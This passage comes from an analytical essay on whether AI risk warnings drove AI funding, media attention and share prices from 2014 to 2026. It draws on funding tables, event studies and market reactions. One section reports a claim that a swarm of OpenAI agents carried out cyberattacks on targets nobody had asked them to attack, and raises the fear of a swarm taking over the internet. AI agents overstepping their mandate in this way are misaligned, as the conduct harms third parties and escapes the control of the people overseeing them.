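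Safe Superintelligence raised another $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion. OODA Loop attributed this to investors' appetite for AI start-ups led by prominent researchers, and Sutskever would have been prominent whatever he had promised to build. Google's parent company Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia also invested, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*. Nvidia bought a further, substantial stake in July 2026, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Safe Superintelligence said the deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Nvidia had a clear commercial motive, since it sells the chips that such a company needs. By August 2026 Safe Superintelligence had raised a total of $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language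 model* (2026).

### Employees who came because of safety

The evidence about employees is mostly individual cases and impressions. A 2023 *New York Times* article, quoted by Torres, credits effective altruists with inspiring many young people to work on AI risk and describes many of Anthropic's early hires as members of the movement. Anthropic had about 40 employees when it announced its second funding round, so those early hires numbered at most a few dozen.

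Career advice probably sent some people to AI laboratories. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, presented its 2017 interview with Amodei as an episode on how to become an AI researcher. It has also recommended jobs at Anthropic, mostly in safety-related roles. Joe Carlsmith, who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, wrote that working there might be his best way to help the transition to advanced AI go well, though he was not confident of this. He was drawn partly by the chance to help design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude.

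Amodei's move from AI safety to making AI more capable is well documented. By 2020 he was one of the leaders of the team that built GPT-3.

It is hard to count how many others made the same move, because a lot of safety work also makes AI more useful. A researcher could therefore help speed up AI without leaving a safety team. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and several colleagues published a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. The method makes a model easier to steer, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Tallinn told Manifold that developers turn nearly every advance in safety into an advance in capability almost at once.

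People have also left the AI laboratories because of their fears. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Alexander counts dozens of such departures, including Jacob Coxon's. These departures may have slowed the companies a little, but they did not undo the work these people had already done.

Warnings about AI did not necessarily draw worried employees into the field. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Many people evidently work on AI despite fearing it, and some must have chosen the field before they began to worry.

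### Whether they would have built AI anyway

Sutskever almost certainly would have worked on AI even if he had not been worried about its risks, since he was a leading AI researcher at Google before OpenAI existed. Carlsmith probably would not have joined an AI company without that worry, but his work on shaping a model's character is less likely to speed up AGI than training larger models.

Amodei is a harder case because, if few people believed in scaling in 2019, as he says, few others were ready to do what his team did. Some critics of Anthropic think a product like ChatGPT would have come years later without his team, since Google had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and still did not put a chatbot on the market first. They probably overstate how hard the team was to replace, because Sutskever had made much the same case for bigger computers at OpenAI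 in 2017.

Like most of OpenAI's first recruits, Anthropic's founders were already building AI when they left to start the company. Their move created a competitor that could raise additional money and hire additional staff, and it gave OpenAI a new reason to hurry.

### Whether they made the field safer

Anthropic's defenders reply that a careful company among the leaders can influence the others to adopt better practices. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen, and that it could have released Claude much earlier but waited over safety concerns. Anthropic also argues that some safety problems appear only in large models, so researchers need large models to study them.

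There is some evidence that competitors copied Anthropic. In September 2023 it published a "responsible scaling policy", which required stronger precautions as its models became more capable, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published their own. But the British government had asked leading AI companies for such policies before its summit on AI safety that November, so the two companies might have written them anyway. Anthropic may deserve some credit for the request, since it had promoted the idea to British and American officials.

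Anthropic's influence on regulation has been more mixed. It supported government oversight in general, but in 2024 it lobbied to weaken a California safety bill, SB 1047, so that the state could not enforce the rules until harm had occurred. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's October 2026 share prospectus that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI. If he is right, Anthropic can still set an example for its rivals in testing and monitoring models, though not in stopping development.

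## AI funding and public attention in 2023: product releases or warnings

By 2023, companies like Anthropic no longer had to look for investors who feared AI. After ChatGPT's release, technology firms committed billions of dollars to the laboratories that built large language models. In the same months, Hinton, Musk and hundreds of other prominent people warned that AI might end in catastrophe. If warnings raise investment, the effect should have been large that year, but it is hard to separate from the effect of the new products that companies kept releasing between the warnings.

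### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

| Date | Releases and money | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | – |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft invests $10 billion in OpenAI | – |
| Early February | Microsoft relaunches its search engine, Bing, with an OpenAI model | – |
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | – |
| 21 March | Google gives some users access to its chatbot, Bard | – |
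| 22 March | – | Letter calling for a six-month pause |
| 1 May | – | Hinton's warning on leaving Google |
| 23 May | Anthropic announces $450 million of new funding | – |
| 24 May | Nvidia forecasts far higher sales than analysts expected | – |
| 30 May | Nvidia's market value reaches $1 trillion | Extinction statement |

Microsoft invested in OpenAI on 23 January 2023 (Verdict, 2023), 58 days before the pause letter. According to AI Impacts (2023), a research group that studies the future of AI, this was the largest investment in an AI company up to that time. The letter therefore could not have influenced the largest deal of the year, though it may have affected other investors.

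In its open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it. Altman did not, and complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). No laboratory announced a pause. The letter is dated 22 March, but most newspapers reported it about a week later, so a researcher looking for a jump in funding or attention on the day of the warning would have to choose which date to use.

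Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Four weeks later, he signed the extinction statement, a 22-word sentence from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Neither Musk, Wozniak nor anyone from Meta signed.

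Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said the statement was short because people lose the main message of a longer text or object to its details. Meyer suspects the lack of detail helped attract Altman and Amodei, because the sentence made AI sound powerful without limiting what their companies could do.

The two warnings may have affected investors differently. Someone who took the pause letter seriously had a reason to invest less, because a company that had to stop training models for six months would have been a worse investment. The extinction statement did not call for any work to stop. Treating the two warnings as the same kind of event could therefore hide an effect of either one.

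Nvidia reached a market value of $1 trillion on the day the extinction statement came out, but most of the rise had come the week before, after the company's sales forecast.

### Newspaper coverage and online searches

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) covers 5,846 articles about AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and The Times of India. The monthly average rose from 132 articles in the six months before ChatGPT's launch to 842 in the six months after it.

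ChatGPT cannot account for all of that increase. The second period ran until 31 May 2023, so it includes the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the first two days of the extinction statement. Ryazanov and colleagues also found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages and so could have exaggerated the rise.

To analyze what the articles said, they used software that labels sentences by the kind of situation described, such as a warning or a risk. The share of articles with at least one label related to danger rose from 37.7% in the first six months to 44.8% in the second, which implies an increase from about 300 such articles to about 2,260. Articles with no such label also increased, from about 490 to about 2,790, which is more than fivefold.

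The labels for danger also covered crime, weapons and deception, so most of those 2,260 articles were probably not about extinction. Two people read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from after. Much of the increase came from worries about particular uses of AI, such as fraud. The share about vague or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, and some of these sentences may have come from coverage of the letter and the statement.

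Karanouh (2023), in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, offers cleaner evidence because her data stop on 29 March. She counted headlines about AI or ChatGPT from 100 popular news sources, most of them American or European. The count rose from 748 in December 2022 to 2,716 in February 2023, so coverage had already more than tripled a month before the pause letter. She attributes the increase to ChatGPT and the products that followed it. The wording of the headlines fits that explanation, since "stock" appeared 396 times and "launch" 351 times, while "ethic" appeared 52 times.

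Online searches also rose before the letter. Stewart (2023) examined Google Trends data in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, written for AI Impacts on 23 February 2023. American searches for OpenAI had increased about fifteenfold since ChatGPT came out, to roughly the level of searches for Samsung. Worldwide searches about AI had tripled in less than a year. For most of the previous decade, people had searched for AI about as often as for dinosaurs, so the warnings of 2014 and 2015 do not seem to have created lasting public curiosity about it.

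Stewart also looked at Google searches about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. These had roughly quadrupled in two years but were about as rare as searches about colonising the moon. He could not tell by eye whether ChatGPT had affected them. If interest in the dangers of AI was already growing for other reasons, ChatGPT did not cause all of the later alarm. However, Google Trends is unreliable for such rare searches.

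Opinion pieces in Swedish newspapers show the same order of events on a much smaller scale. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) found 74 that were really about AI between 2000 and October 2023. The number began to rise in January 2023, and most of the increase concerned immediate risks such as biased software. Only 11 were mainly about long-term or existential risks, and none of those was by a politician. One, prompted by ChatGPT, appeared in *Göteborgs-Posten* on 18 February, more than a month before the pause letter. It accused AI companies of playing "Russian roulette" and argued that systems like ChatGPT were only a small step from AGI.

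None of these studies reports daily figures for late March and late May, which we would need to tell whether the letter and the statement each caused a separate jump. Ryazanov and colleagues recorded when each article came out, so someone could extract a daily series from their data. It would probably show a jump in articles about danger on both occasions, since newspapers covered both warnings heavily. A more useful test would be whether articles about AI companies and products also increased.

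### Investment from 2014 to 2025

The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), has the longest data series on AI funding. The series adds up the value of mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and public offerings involving AI companies worldwide.

| Year | Corporate investment in AI ($ billion) | Change on the year before |
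|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 19.0 | +31% |
| 2015 | 25.4 | +34% |
| 2016 | 33.8 | +33% |
| 2017 | 53.7 | +59% |
| 2018 | 79.6 | +48% |
| 2019 | 103.3 | +30% |
| 2020 | 221.9 | +115% |
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% |
| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% |

Total AI funding fell in 2023, the year of the most famous warnings. It had grown fastest in 2020 and 2021, when interest rates were low and there was no comparable warning. After Bostrom's book, Hawking's interview and the first open letter, growth barely changed, going from 31% in 2014 to 34% in 2015 and 33% in 2016.

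The table does not show the awareness effect, but it is poorly suited to detecting it. According to Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), the series leaves out companies' spending on their own research and equipment, so it omits Google's budget for DeepMind. One large takeover can also cause a spike. Most of the money did not go to AGI. AI Impacts examined a small sample of companies that a business database classed as AI firms and found that many used fairly simple technology or did not depend on AI for their main business. If investment in OpenAI had doubled in 2016, the increase would not have been noticeable in a total of $33.8 billion.

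Venture capital, the money that specialist funds and some large companies invest in young firms, followed a similar path. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts venture capital investment in AI at $257.3 billion in 2021, $123.6 billion in 2023 and $258.7 billion in 2025. Funding for start-ups of every kind fell sharply after 2021, so the fall in AI funding doesn't mean that nothing was attracting investors to AI.

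AI companies did well in 2023 compared with other start-ups. Tech Brew (2023) reported in September that their share of American venture money had reached 26% that year, up from an average of about 12% from 2018 to 2022. According to McBride (2023), in *AI hype sends funding for the sector’s startups soaring to $17.9 billion*, the value of AI deals in the third quarter was 27% higher than a year before, while start-up deals overall had fallen by 31%. Investors had seen both the products and the warnings by then, so this comparison doesn't show which of them made AI more attractive than other technology.

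### Why generative AI funding rose almost eightfold

Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, is closer to what the warnings were about. Funding for it grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion, according to a passage from the 2024 AI Index that Swoboda and colleagues quote.

A handful of deals produced most of this increase. In *Generative AI VC Trends*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook, Burke (2023) counted $23.2 billion of investment in generative AI by 15 October 2023. Of that, $7.9 billion was conventional venture capital, and $15.3 billion came from deals that Microsoft and Amazon made with OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection AI, a company building a chatbot. Burke separated these deals because they ran over several years and partly consisted of computing services rather than cash. Without them, investors were on course only to match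 what they had spent on generative AI in 2021.

AI start-ups raised close to $50 billion in 2023, up 9% from $45.8 billion in 2022, according to Crunchbase data reported by TechNode Global (2024). OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection raised $18 billion of that, leaving about $32 billion for the rest of the AI industry, which had a bad year. Any explanation of the boom has to account for both the few very large investments in companies that train large models and investors' much weaker interest in other AI firms.

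Quarterly figures show the timing in more detail. The table uses CB Insights' *State of AI* (2024), whose totals cover start-ups in all kinds of AI.

| Quarter | Total funding ($ billion) | Rounds of $100 million or more | Value of those rounds ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2022 | 11.7 | 27 | 5.8 |
| January–March 2023 | 17.5 | 11 | 12.2 |
| April–June 2023 | 12.1 | 27 | 6.0 |
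| July–September 2023 | 11.8 | 30 | 6.1 |
| October–December 2023 | 10.6 | 20 | 4.7 |
| January–March 2024 | 13.1 | 22 | 8.1 |

AI funding appears to peak in the first quarter of 2023, but that quarter's total almost certainly includes $10 billion from Microsoft. Without that investment, total funding rose from about $7.5 billion in the first quarter to $12.1 billion in the second, and the value of the large rounds rose from about $2.2 billion to $6.0 billion. The pause letter came out ten days before the second quarter began, so the timing of the increase appears to fit the awareness effect very well.

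Investors made 27 large deals in the second quarter of 2023, the same number as in the last quarter of 2022, which was mostly over when ChatGPT was released. The first quarter of 2023 was unusually quiet, so the increase from the first quarter to the second may simply have been a return to normal. It may also have been a delayed response to ChatGPT, since investors who became excited in December could easily have taken until April or May to choose a company and agree on a price. The extinction statement had no visible effect on the total, which was slightly lower in the quarter after it.

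Data companies also disagree about how much was invested in AI. For the third quarter of 2023, CB Insights counted $11.8 billion and PitchBook $17.9 billion. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2023), which left out the technology giants' largest investments, counted $4.11 billion. Early totals can also change a lot. CB Insights' *State of AI* (2023) originally put the first quarter at $5.4 billion from 554 deals, and a year later the company put it at $17.5 billion from 997. Microsoft's $10 billion investment probably explains most of the added money, but not the more than 400 added deals. Anyone who compared the first published figures for two quarters could therefore have found an increase that didn't happen or missed one that did.

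### Deals before and after the warnings

Individual deals are easier to date than funding totals, although investors usually decide well before the announcement. The table lists some of the largest 2023 deals with companies that train their own models. "Possibly" means only that the timing does not rule out an influence.

| Deal | Date | Could the warnings have influenced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI, $10 billion | 23 January | No, it came before both |
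| Anthropic, $300 million | March | Very unlikely, since talks must have begun before the pause letter |
| OpenAI share sale, $300 million | April | Very unlikely, so soon after the pause letter |
| Anthropic, $450 million | 23 May | Possibly the pause letter, but not the extinction statement |
| Cohere, $270 million | April–June | Possibly the pause letter |
| Mistral AI, more than $100 million | June | Possibly the pause letter, with little time for the extinction statement |
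| Inflection AI, $1.3 billion | April–June | Possibly the pause letter, with little time for the extinction statement |
| Amazon and Anthropic, up to $4 billion | September | Possibly both |
| Google and Anthropic, up to $2 billion | A few weeks later | Possibly both |

Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dominate generative AI funding* (2023) gives the dates of the OpenAI and Anthropic deals in the first half of the year. Quartz (2023) places the Cohere and Inflection rounds in the second quarter, and SiliconANGLE (2023) gives the dates of Amazon's and Google's deals.

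These deals total about $18.7 billion. For $10.6 billion of that, the timing rules out, or very nearly rules out, any influence from the two warnings. The other $8.1 billion is the most they could have brought to these companies in 2023, and the true figure is probably far lower.

Amazon and Google account for $6 billion of the $8.1 billion, and both had strong reasons to invest that were unrelated to AI's dangers. They rent out computing power, and their competitor Microsoft had already partnered with OpenAI. Burke describes such investments as "round-trip deals", in which the start-up promises to use the investor's cloud service. The pause letter might have helped persuade someone at Amazon that the technology was important, but the business reasons are enough to explain the deal.

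The letter could have influenced some of the deals that came soon after it. Mistral, a French start-up, raised its money four weeks after its founding, according to Carta's *It's been a tough year to raise VC*. If investors could commit more than $100 million to a new company that quickly, some of them could also have reacted to a letter within four weeks. Even so, this would add only OpenAI's $300 million share sale in April, and perhaps part of Anthropic's $300 million round in March, to the amount the letter might have influenced.

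Journalists and analysts at the time attributed the boom to products. Melissa Incera, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence (2024), said the possible uses of generative AI "gave investors something to be excited about" while high interest rates were slowing other deals. Tech Brew and Quartz credited the hype around ChatGPT. This is weak evidence against an effect of warnings, because investors impressed by talk of extinction would be unlikely to give that as their reason for investing.

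### ChatGPT as the cause of both

Swoboda and colleagues discuss investment as part of what they call the Distraction Argument, which holds that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. One of its premises is the claim in *Nature* that such talk encourages investment. They reply that there is no evidence for this, and that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry.

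They have two further replies. The first is that a warning about catastrophe need not present AI as an all-powerful machine that firms and nations must build whatever the consequences. Some researchers worry, for instance, that people could use existing chatbots and biological design software to create weapons. This is a fair answer to *Nature*, which had generalised about all doomsday talk, but it applies less well to the extinction statement, because most investors would take a comparison with nuclear war to mean that AI is powerful.

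Their other reply is that extra investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones. This is relevant to the Distraction Argument but not to the awareness effect, because investment that brings AGI closer still does so when some of the money also pays for research on biased software.

The order of events in 2023 mostly supports the view that product releases drove AI funding and public attention. AI headlines and searches for OpenAI had surged, and Microsoft had increased its investment, before the pause letter was published. The letter was about systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was already out. This explanation is also simpler, because both sides agree that ChatGPT attracted investors, and the critics add warnings as a second cause.

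Burke's breakdown by type of product is a better test than the order of events. Venture funding for AI coding assistants rose by 457% in a year, to $369 million, which Burke links to GPT-4's record-breaking results on programming tests. Funding also grew quickly for AI in law, finance and education, but the number of deals fell sharply for companies working on music, video and speech recognition. Trying GPT-4 would have given an investor good reasons to choose a coding assistant over a music generator, while fear of extinction would have given no reason to prefer either.

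The same evidence is less informative about the companies that a warning would be most likely to help. Warnings that AI could threaten humanity are about the most powerful models, and the companies that train those models also received most of the money. GPT-4 and the warnings both made those companies look important, so their effects on funding are harder to separate.

### How large an effect could have gone unnoticed

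Swoboda and colleagues are right that nobody has shown that the warnings raised investment. That counts against the claim only to the extent that people have looked for an effect, and Swoboda and colleagues cite no study that tried to measure one. An interrupted time series of yearly or quarterly totals could not have shown whether the warnings raised investment, because there were too few quarters and too many other events.

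If the pause letter had increased AI funding in the second quarter of 2023 by 10%, it would have added about $1.1 billion on CB Insights' figures, less than Inflection raised in a single round. If Inflection had announced that round a week later, in July, the quarter's total would have fallen by more than the letter had added. An effect of that size would matter a great deal to the people who wrote the letter, but nobody could detect it in the funding totals.

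A very large effect would have been easier to detect. If the extinction statement had doubled the rate of investment in AI, CB Insights should have counted about $24 billion a quarter in the second half of 2023, but it counted $11.8 billion and then $10.6 billion. Only an equally large, unrelated fall in investment could have hidden such an effect, and high interest rates were already reducing funding before the statement came out.

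The totals are also consistent with warnings having reduced investment. The pause letter may have deterred some investors who expected governments to intervene, while GPT-4 attracted more. The number of AI deals fell from 997 in the first quarter of 2023 to 878 in the last, but it had also fallen during 2022, from 1,162 to 815.

Data on individual deals could be more informative than another quarterly chart, because investors record when they first met a company and when they offered it money. If many investors first met with AI laboratories in the last week of March, after newspapers reported the letter but more than two weeks after GPT-4's release, that would be evidence for the awareness effect. Bard had also just appeared, however, so a sudden rise in meetings would need to be compared with the behavior of investors who had not seen the letter. These records are private, and no one seems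 to have collected them.

### Whether earlier warnings led to ChatGPT

Swoboda and colleagues treat ChatGPT as a rival explanation to the warnings, but it may also be an effect of earlier ones. Someone can accept the order of events in 2023 and still argue that the warnings of 2014 and 2015, including Bostrom's book, helped to create OpenAI, whose ChatGPT brought in the money. On that view, Microsoft's $10 billion was partly a result of warnings, even though it came before the pause letter.

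A regression on 2023 data could not test whether earlier warnings increased funding and attention that year by contributing to OpenAI's founding in 2015. The evidence that warnings led to OpenAI's founding is mixed. Altman admired Bostrom's book, but his private case for starting the laboratory was that AI was coming anyway and somebody other than Google should build it. The effect also depends on how much later a popular chatbot would have appeared without OpenAI. Google released a chatbot to some of the public less than four months after ChatGPT came out, but it was hurrying to catch up and might otherwise have waited another year or more.

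Investors' interest in AI had also been growing long before ChatGPT. Corporate investment grew almost twenty-five-fold between 2013 and 2021, from $14.6 billion to $360.7 billion. Many of the funds that bought into AI laboratories in 2023 had therefore spent years learning about the field, and some of their partners had presumably read Bostrom or heard Musk's speeches. They might have reacted faster to ChatGPT because they already believed AI could become enormously powerful. But they had also seen AlphaGo win and AI companies make money, and investment grew steadily from 2014 to 2016, with no sign that the early warnings made investors as a group keener.

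## How share prices respond to warnings and to new models

Daily share prices give a more detailed record than quarterly funding totals. OpenAI and Anthropic still had no listed shares in September 2026, so prices show only what investors expected of related companies, such as their chip suppliers, shareholders and competitors.

### Prices around 29 model releases

Borri and colleagues ranked US shares by how closely each had followed AI use over the previous 13 weeks. They measured use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 400 language models and that they estimate handles about 2% of the world's AI use. For each week from January 2024 to April 2026, they combined the growth in text processed, money spent and active users into one index. A share has a high "AI beta" if it tends to beat the market in weeks when this index grows quickly.

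They then compared the fifth of shares with the highest AI betas to the fifth with the lowest, around 29 "frontier" releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and 36 releases by other companies. The table shows how far the high-beta shares beat the low-beta shares on average, in percentage points. The t-statistic, in brackets, is that average divided by its standard error. Researchers usually want a value of about 2 before calling a result statistically significant.

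| Trading days counted | Frontier releases, unadjusted | Frontier, adjusted for the market | Frontier, fullest adjustment | Other releases, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day before to day after | 1.13 (2.59) | 1.09 (2.21) | 0.61 (1.62) | 0.46 (1.49) |
| Release day and next day | 0.70 (1.95) | 0.68 (1.78) | 0.45 (1.53) | 0.38 (1.58) |
| Release day to fifth day after | 1.73 (3.31) | 1.23 (2.12) | 0.93 (1.80) | 0.98 (2.60) |

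High-beta shares beat low-beta shares by 1.73 points over the longest window, which is the strongest result, but the releases do not explain all of that lead. High-beta shares also did better in weeks without a frontier release, by 0.34% a week, which amounts to about 0.4 points over six trading days. The fullest adjustment, which allows for other known patterns such as the tendency of recent winners to keep winning, reduces the lead to 0.93 points, with a t-statistic slightly below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

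The uncertainty is probably larger than these figures imply, because some releases come close together. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 and Google released Gemini 1.5 Flash the next day, so two of the 29 windows cover almost the same prices. It is also unclear whether frontier releases affect share prices more than others do. The 0.75-point difference between 1.73 and 0.98 has a standard error of about 0.65, calculated from the published t-statistics, so its t-statistic is only 1.2.

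High-beta shares began to outperform before the frontier model releases. Investors may have expected the new models, or the shares may have been rising for other reasons. The lead reached about 3.5 points over the period from five trading days before a release to ten days after it.

A company with a high AI beta doesn't necessarily make AI. In the S&P 500, AppLovin, whose software helps app developers advertise, has the highest AI beta, and the vaccine maker Moderna has the lowest. The chipmaker AMD is among the fifteen lowest. The study therefore suggests that model releases raise the relative value of companies that do well when people use more AI, but it doesn't show that money flows into AGI.

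Government bonds give less reason to think that releases excite investors. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major releases and stayed down for weeks, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that faster growth should raise interest rates, so the fall suggests that the models disappointed investors on average. Both findings could be right, because a release can make some companies look better than others without raising expectations for overall growth.

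### The warnings of 2023

Nobody seems to have published a similar study of the pause letter or the extinction statement. The closest result is about the launch of ChatGPT. Borri and colleagues cite work by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, who found that after the launch, companies whose workers do many tasks that generative AI could perform gained about 5% relative to companies whose workers do few such tasks.

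The pause letter's effect on share prices could be studied. In Borri and colleagues' data, the lead of high-beta shares levelled off about five trading days after a frontier release. If investors reacted to GPT-4 as they did to later models, most of their reaction was over when the letter came out, six trading days after GPT-4's release.

But the Federal Reserve raised interest rates on the same day, in the middle of a banking crisis. The extinction statement came out on the first trading day after American leaders agreed, over a weekend, to raise the government's debt limit.

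### Amodei's call for a slowdown

A warning in September 2026 had a more visible effect on prices. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down how fast they make their models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

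Amodei's plan was milder than this might suggest. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that their governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first. He also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them.

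Altman and Musk supported him over the weekend. The table shows how share prices changed on Monday 14 September. The figures for Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are from that morning, and the rest are from the close.

| Group | Change on 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chipmakers and their suppliers | Nvidia −3.36%, AMD −4.4%, Broadcom −4.77%, Micron −5.25%, ASML −7.25% |
| Large buyers of chips | Alphabet almost +2%, Microsoft +1.6%, Meta +1.4%, Amazon −1.6% |
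| Software companies | Autodesk +7.8%, Intuit +5.5%, Adobe +5.3% |
| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| S&P 500 index | −0.48% |

The chip prices come from *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (郑, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The morning prices come from *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026), and the figures for software companies and SoftBank come from *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026). The communication services sector, which Alphabet and Meta dominate, closed 2.79% higher, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), so the two companies probably kept their gains.

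Other news that day was bad for shares. Brent crude oil neared $110 a barrel after an attack on a Saudi pipeline, the yield on 10-year Treasury bonds reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and traders saw an 88% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates on Wednesday. But more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, and expensive oil and borrowing would not explain why chipmakers fell while software companies rose sharply. This split is better evidence than the size of any single fall that investors were reacting to the calls for a slowdown.

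SoftBank's fall is harder to interpret because Altman had said, in an interview published on Saturday, that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public. SoftBank would then have to wait longer to cash in its stake, whatever happened to the pace of research.

### Nvidia's abnormal return

The event-study formula gives a rough idea of how much of Nvidia's fall the wider market does not explain. Assume a β of 2, so that Nvidia normally moves twice as far as the market, and an α of 0. With the S&P 500 as the market:

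Abnormal return = −3.36% − [0 + 2 × (−0.48%)] = −3.36% + 0.96% = −2.40%

Nvidia was worth about $5.26 trillion before the fall, so 2.4% is roughly $126 billion of the $177 billion it lost that day. The choice of β makes a modest difference because the market moved little. A β of 1 would give −2.88%, and a β of 3 would give −1.92%.

The choice of benchmark matters more. The technology sector of the S&P 500 fell by 1.67%, and if Nvidia normally moved in line with that sector, its abnormal return would be only −1.69%. But the other chipmakers in the sector fell for the same reason Nvidia did, so this comparison would remove part of the effect being measured. Using the whole S&P 500 as the benchmark has a weaker form of the same problem, since Nvidia is its largest member.

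An abnormal return of −2.4% is not unusual for a single share. MacKinlay's example used abnormal returns that typically vary by 2% a day. If Nvidia's vary by the same amount, a move at least this large in either direction would occur by chance on nearly one trading day in four. On 27 August, Nvidia had gained $441.5 billion in value after it forecast strong growth, two and a half times what it lost on the Monday after the essay.

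Nvidia's shares were also falling before Amodei published his essay. By 郑's figures, they lost 8.32% in the five trading days after 4 September, ending on Monday, so they must have lost about 5.1% in the four trading days before the essay. Jacob Coxon's resignation post appeared that week, so earlier alarm might explain some of the fall. But Choe notes that investors had worried for some time that AI shares had become too expensive.

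### Why chipmakers fell and their customers rose

Amodei's essay and the pause letter both asked companies to slow down, which the extinction statement did not. That request matters far more to a chipmaker than the danger does, because AI companies that train new models less often should need fewer chips.

The split between chipmakers and their customers fits this explanation. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, companies such as Microsoft and Google could stop building data centres and "just digest what they have". Their revenue could keep rising while their spending fell. If so, Microsoft and Alphabet shares rose partly because investors expected the companies to spend less on AI. A rise in an AI company's share price can therefore mean that investors expect AGI to arrive later.

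Investors were not certain that a slowdown would happen. Luria was sceptical because the laboratories had not announced a halt to training. Another analyst, Dan Ives, thought Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and pointed out that China was not slowing down. President Trump had also rejected the idea. A small fall in the share price can therefore reflect a small chance of a drastic slowdown. If a real slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 30%, for example, an abnormal return of −2.4% implies that investors thought it had become 8 percentage points more likely.

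The fall does not rule out an awareness effect. Some investors may have read that AI could soon take over the internet, concluded that it was more powerful than they had thought, and seen this as a reason to buy chip shares. If that raised Nvidia's price by 1% and the prospect of a slowdown lowered it by 3.4%, the shares would still have fallen by about 2.4%. The net effect on chipmakers that day was almost certainly negative, but a warning without a call for a slowdown might have had a different effect.

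Who gave the warning also matters. Amodei and Altman run companies that use enormous numbers of chips, so investors learned something about future chip orders as well as about the dangers of AI. Bostrom, Hawking and Hinton had no such orders to cut, so an investor who sold Nvidia after Amodei's essay might have ignored the same words from a philosopher like Bostrom.

A week earlier, investors had reacted to a claim about AI's power that included no warning about its risks. On Sunday 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved AGI. When trading resumed on Tuesday after a public holiday, Nvidia fell 2%, while SoftBank rose 2% and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Nvidia had also fallen 0.3% when Huang made a similar claim in March.

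Luria told Roytburg that Astra had made OpenAI the leader again, and that traders sell Nvidia shares to pay for shares in companies like CoreWeave. If he is right, investors cared more about which company had the best model than about whether that model deserved to be called AGI. That makes it less likely that the idea of AGI alone, which warnings supposedly advertise, would move these prices much. However, Huang had an obvious interest in making the claim, so investors may have discounted it.

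### Citrini's essay on AI and jobs

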